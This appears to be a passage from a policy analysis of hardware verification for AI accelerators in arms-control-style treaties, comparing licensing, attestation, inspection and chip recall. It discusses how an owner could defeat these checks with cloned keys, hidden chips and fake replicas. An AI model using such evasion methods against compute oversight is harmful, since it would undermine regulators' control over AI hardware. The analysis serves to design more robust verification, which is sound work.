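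Monthly credential expiry works badly against an owner who clones his own accelerator's key. It mainly makes him repeat his work every month, because he still has the original accelerator, which can renew in the ordinary way. If the accelerator keeps the same *f*, he can pass the new credential on to his clones. If it generates a new *f*, he has to extract that one too, so the issuer would want to repair the weakness he used before renewing any credentials.

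Some proposals go further and would make the accelerator itself stop working. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a processor on the chip that requires a continuing supply of signed certificates from a counterparty, so that a diverted chip becomes useless. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, a regulator signs a licence for a fixed amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops once it has done that much. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, so that no other chip can use it, and a serial number that must increase with each new licence, which prevents reuse.

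If the owner had moved 40 accelerators to a secret site, those accelerators would need licences to do any forbidden work, whatever the clones sign. But if the regulator relies on attestation to decide whom to license, the owner can use the clones' false statements to obtain licences and then take those licences to the secret site. A licence that names a chip also reduces anonymity somewhat, because the regulator learns which chips are still in use and roughly how much they compute.

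### Identifiable attestation

With a certificate for each accelerator, as NVIDIA and Intel use today, the verifier would see the same certificate 41 times on the first day. The authority could revoke it for every verifier that afternoon, without having the key or asking where any signature came from. Several verifiers could also pool their counts of how often each certificate appears.

In return, the states would have to accept that the verifier can track each accelerator for its whole life, which they wanted to avoid. CSET would probably see this as an advantage, since its recommended system depends on knowing where every chip belongs. The loss of anonymity may matter little to a company whose chips serve the public, but a state could refuse to sign the treaty if it exposed a military data centre to this tracking.

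Certificates don't solve the problem of keys used only once. Forty programs with 40 extracted keys would present 40 different valid certificates from the correct building, and the authority would have no reason to revoke any of them.

### Physical inspection

An inspector can find a missing accelerator without any cryptography. Avellar and Grunewald describe visits in which inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against an inventory. If 40 of 10,000 accelerators are missing, a sample of 100 has a one in three chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 500 has an 87% chance. These odds are the same whether the owner copied one key or 40. The checks also preserve anonymous attestation, because an inspector can't use the serial number on a case to work out which signatures the chip made.

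Inspection requires access, staff, an accurate register of chips, and inspectors who are hard to fool. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled chips to China. According to the charges, the conspirators replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas with labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

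Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check a suspicious chip by switching it on and asking for a cryptographic attestation. This test would expose an empty box, but a box with a small computer and an extracted key inside would pass. Inspectors who suspect extraction would need a test that a clone can't pass, such as a large calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time.

Instead of visiting, inspectors could ask owners to send in chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. They expect little disruption, because data centres replace broken chips anyway. One study of 1,056 GPUs found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would replace 45 a year, but 45 requests would have only a one in six chance of catching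 an owner who had hidden 40 of them. Raising the chance to 87% would take 500 requests, eleven times the normal number of replacements. A regulator might get that many chips from an exporter's customers by making it a condition of sale, but a rival state would have to agree to it in the treaty and might well object to sending its military accelerators to a US embassy.
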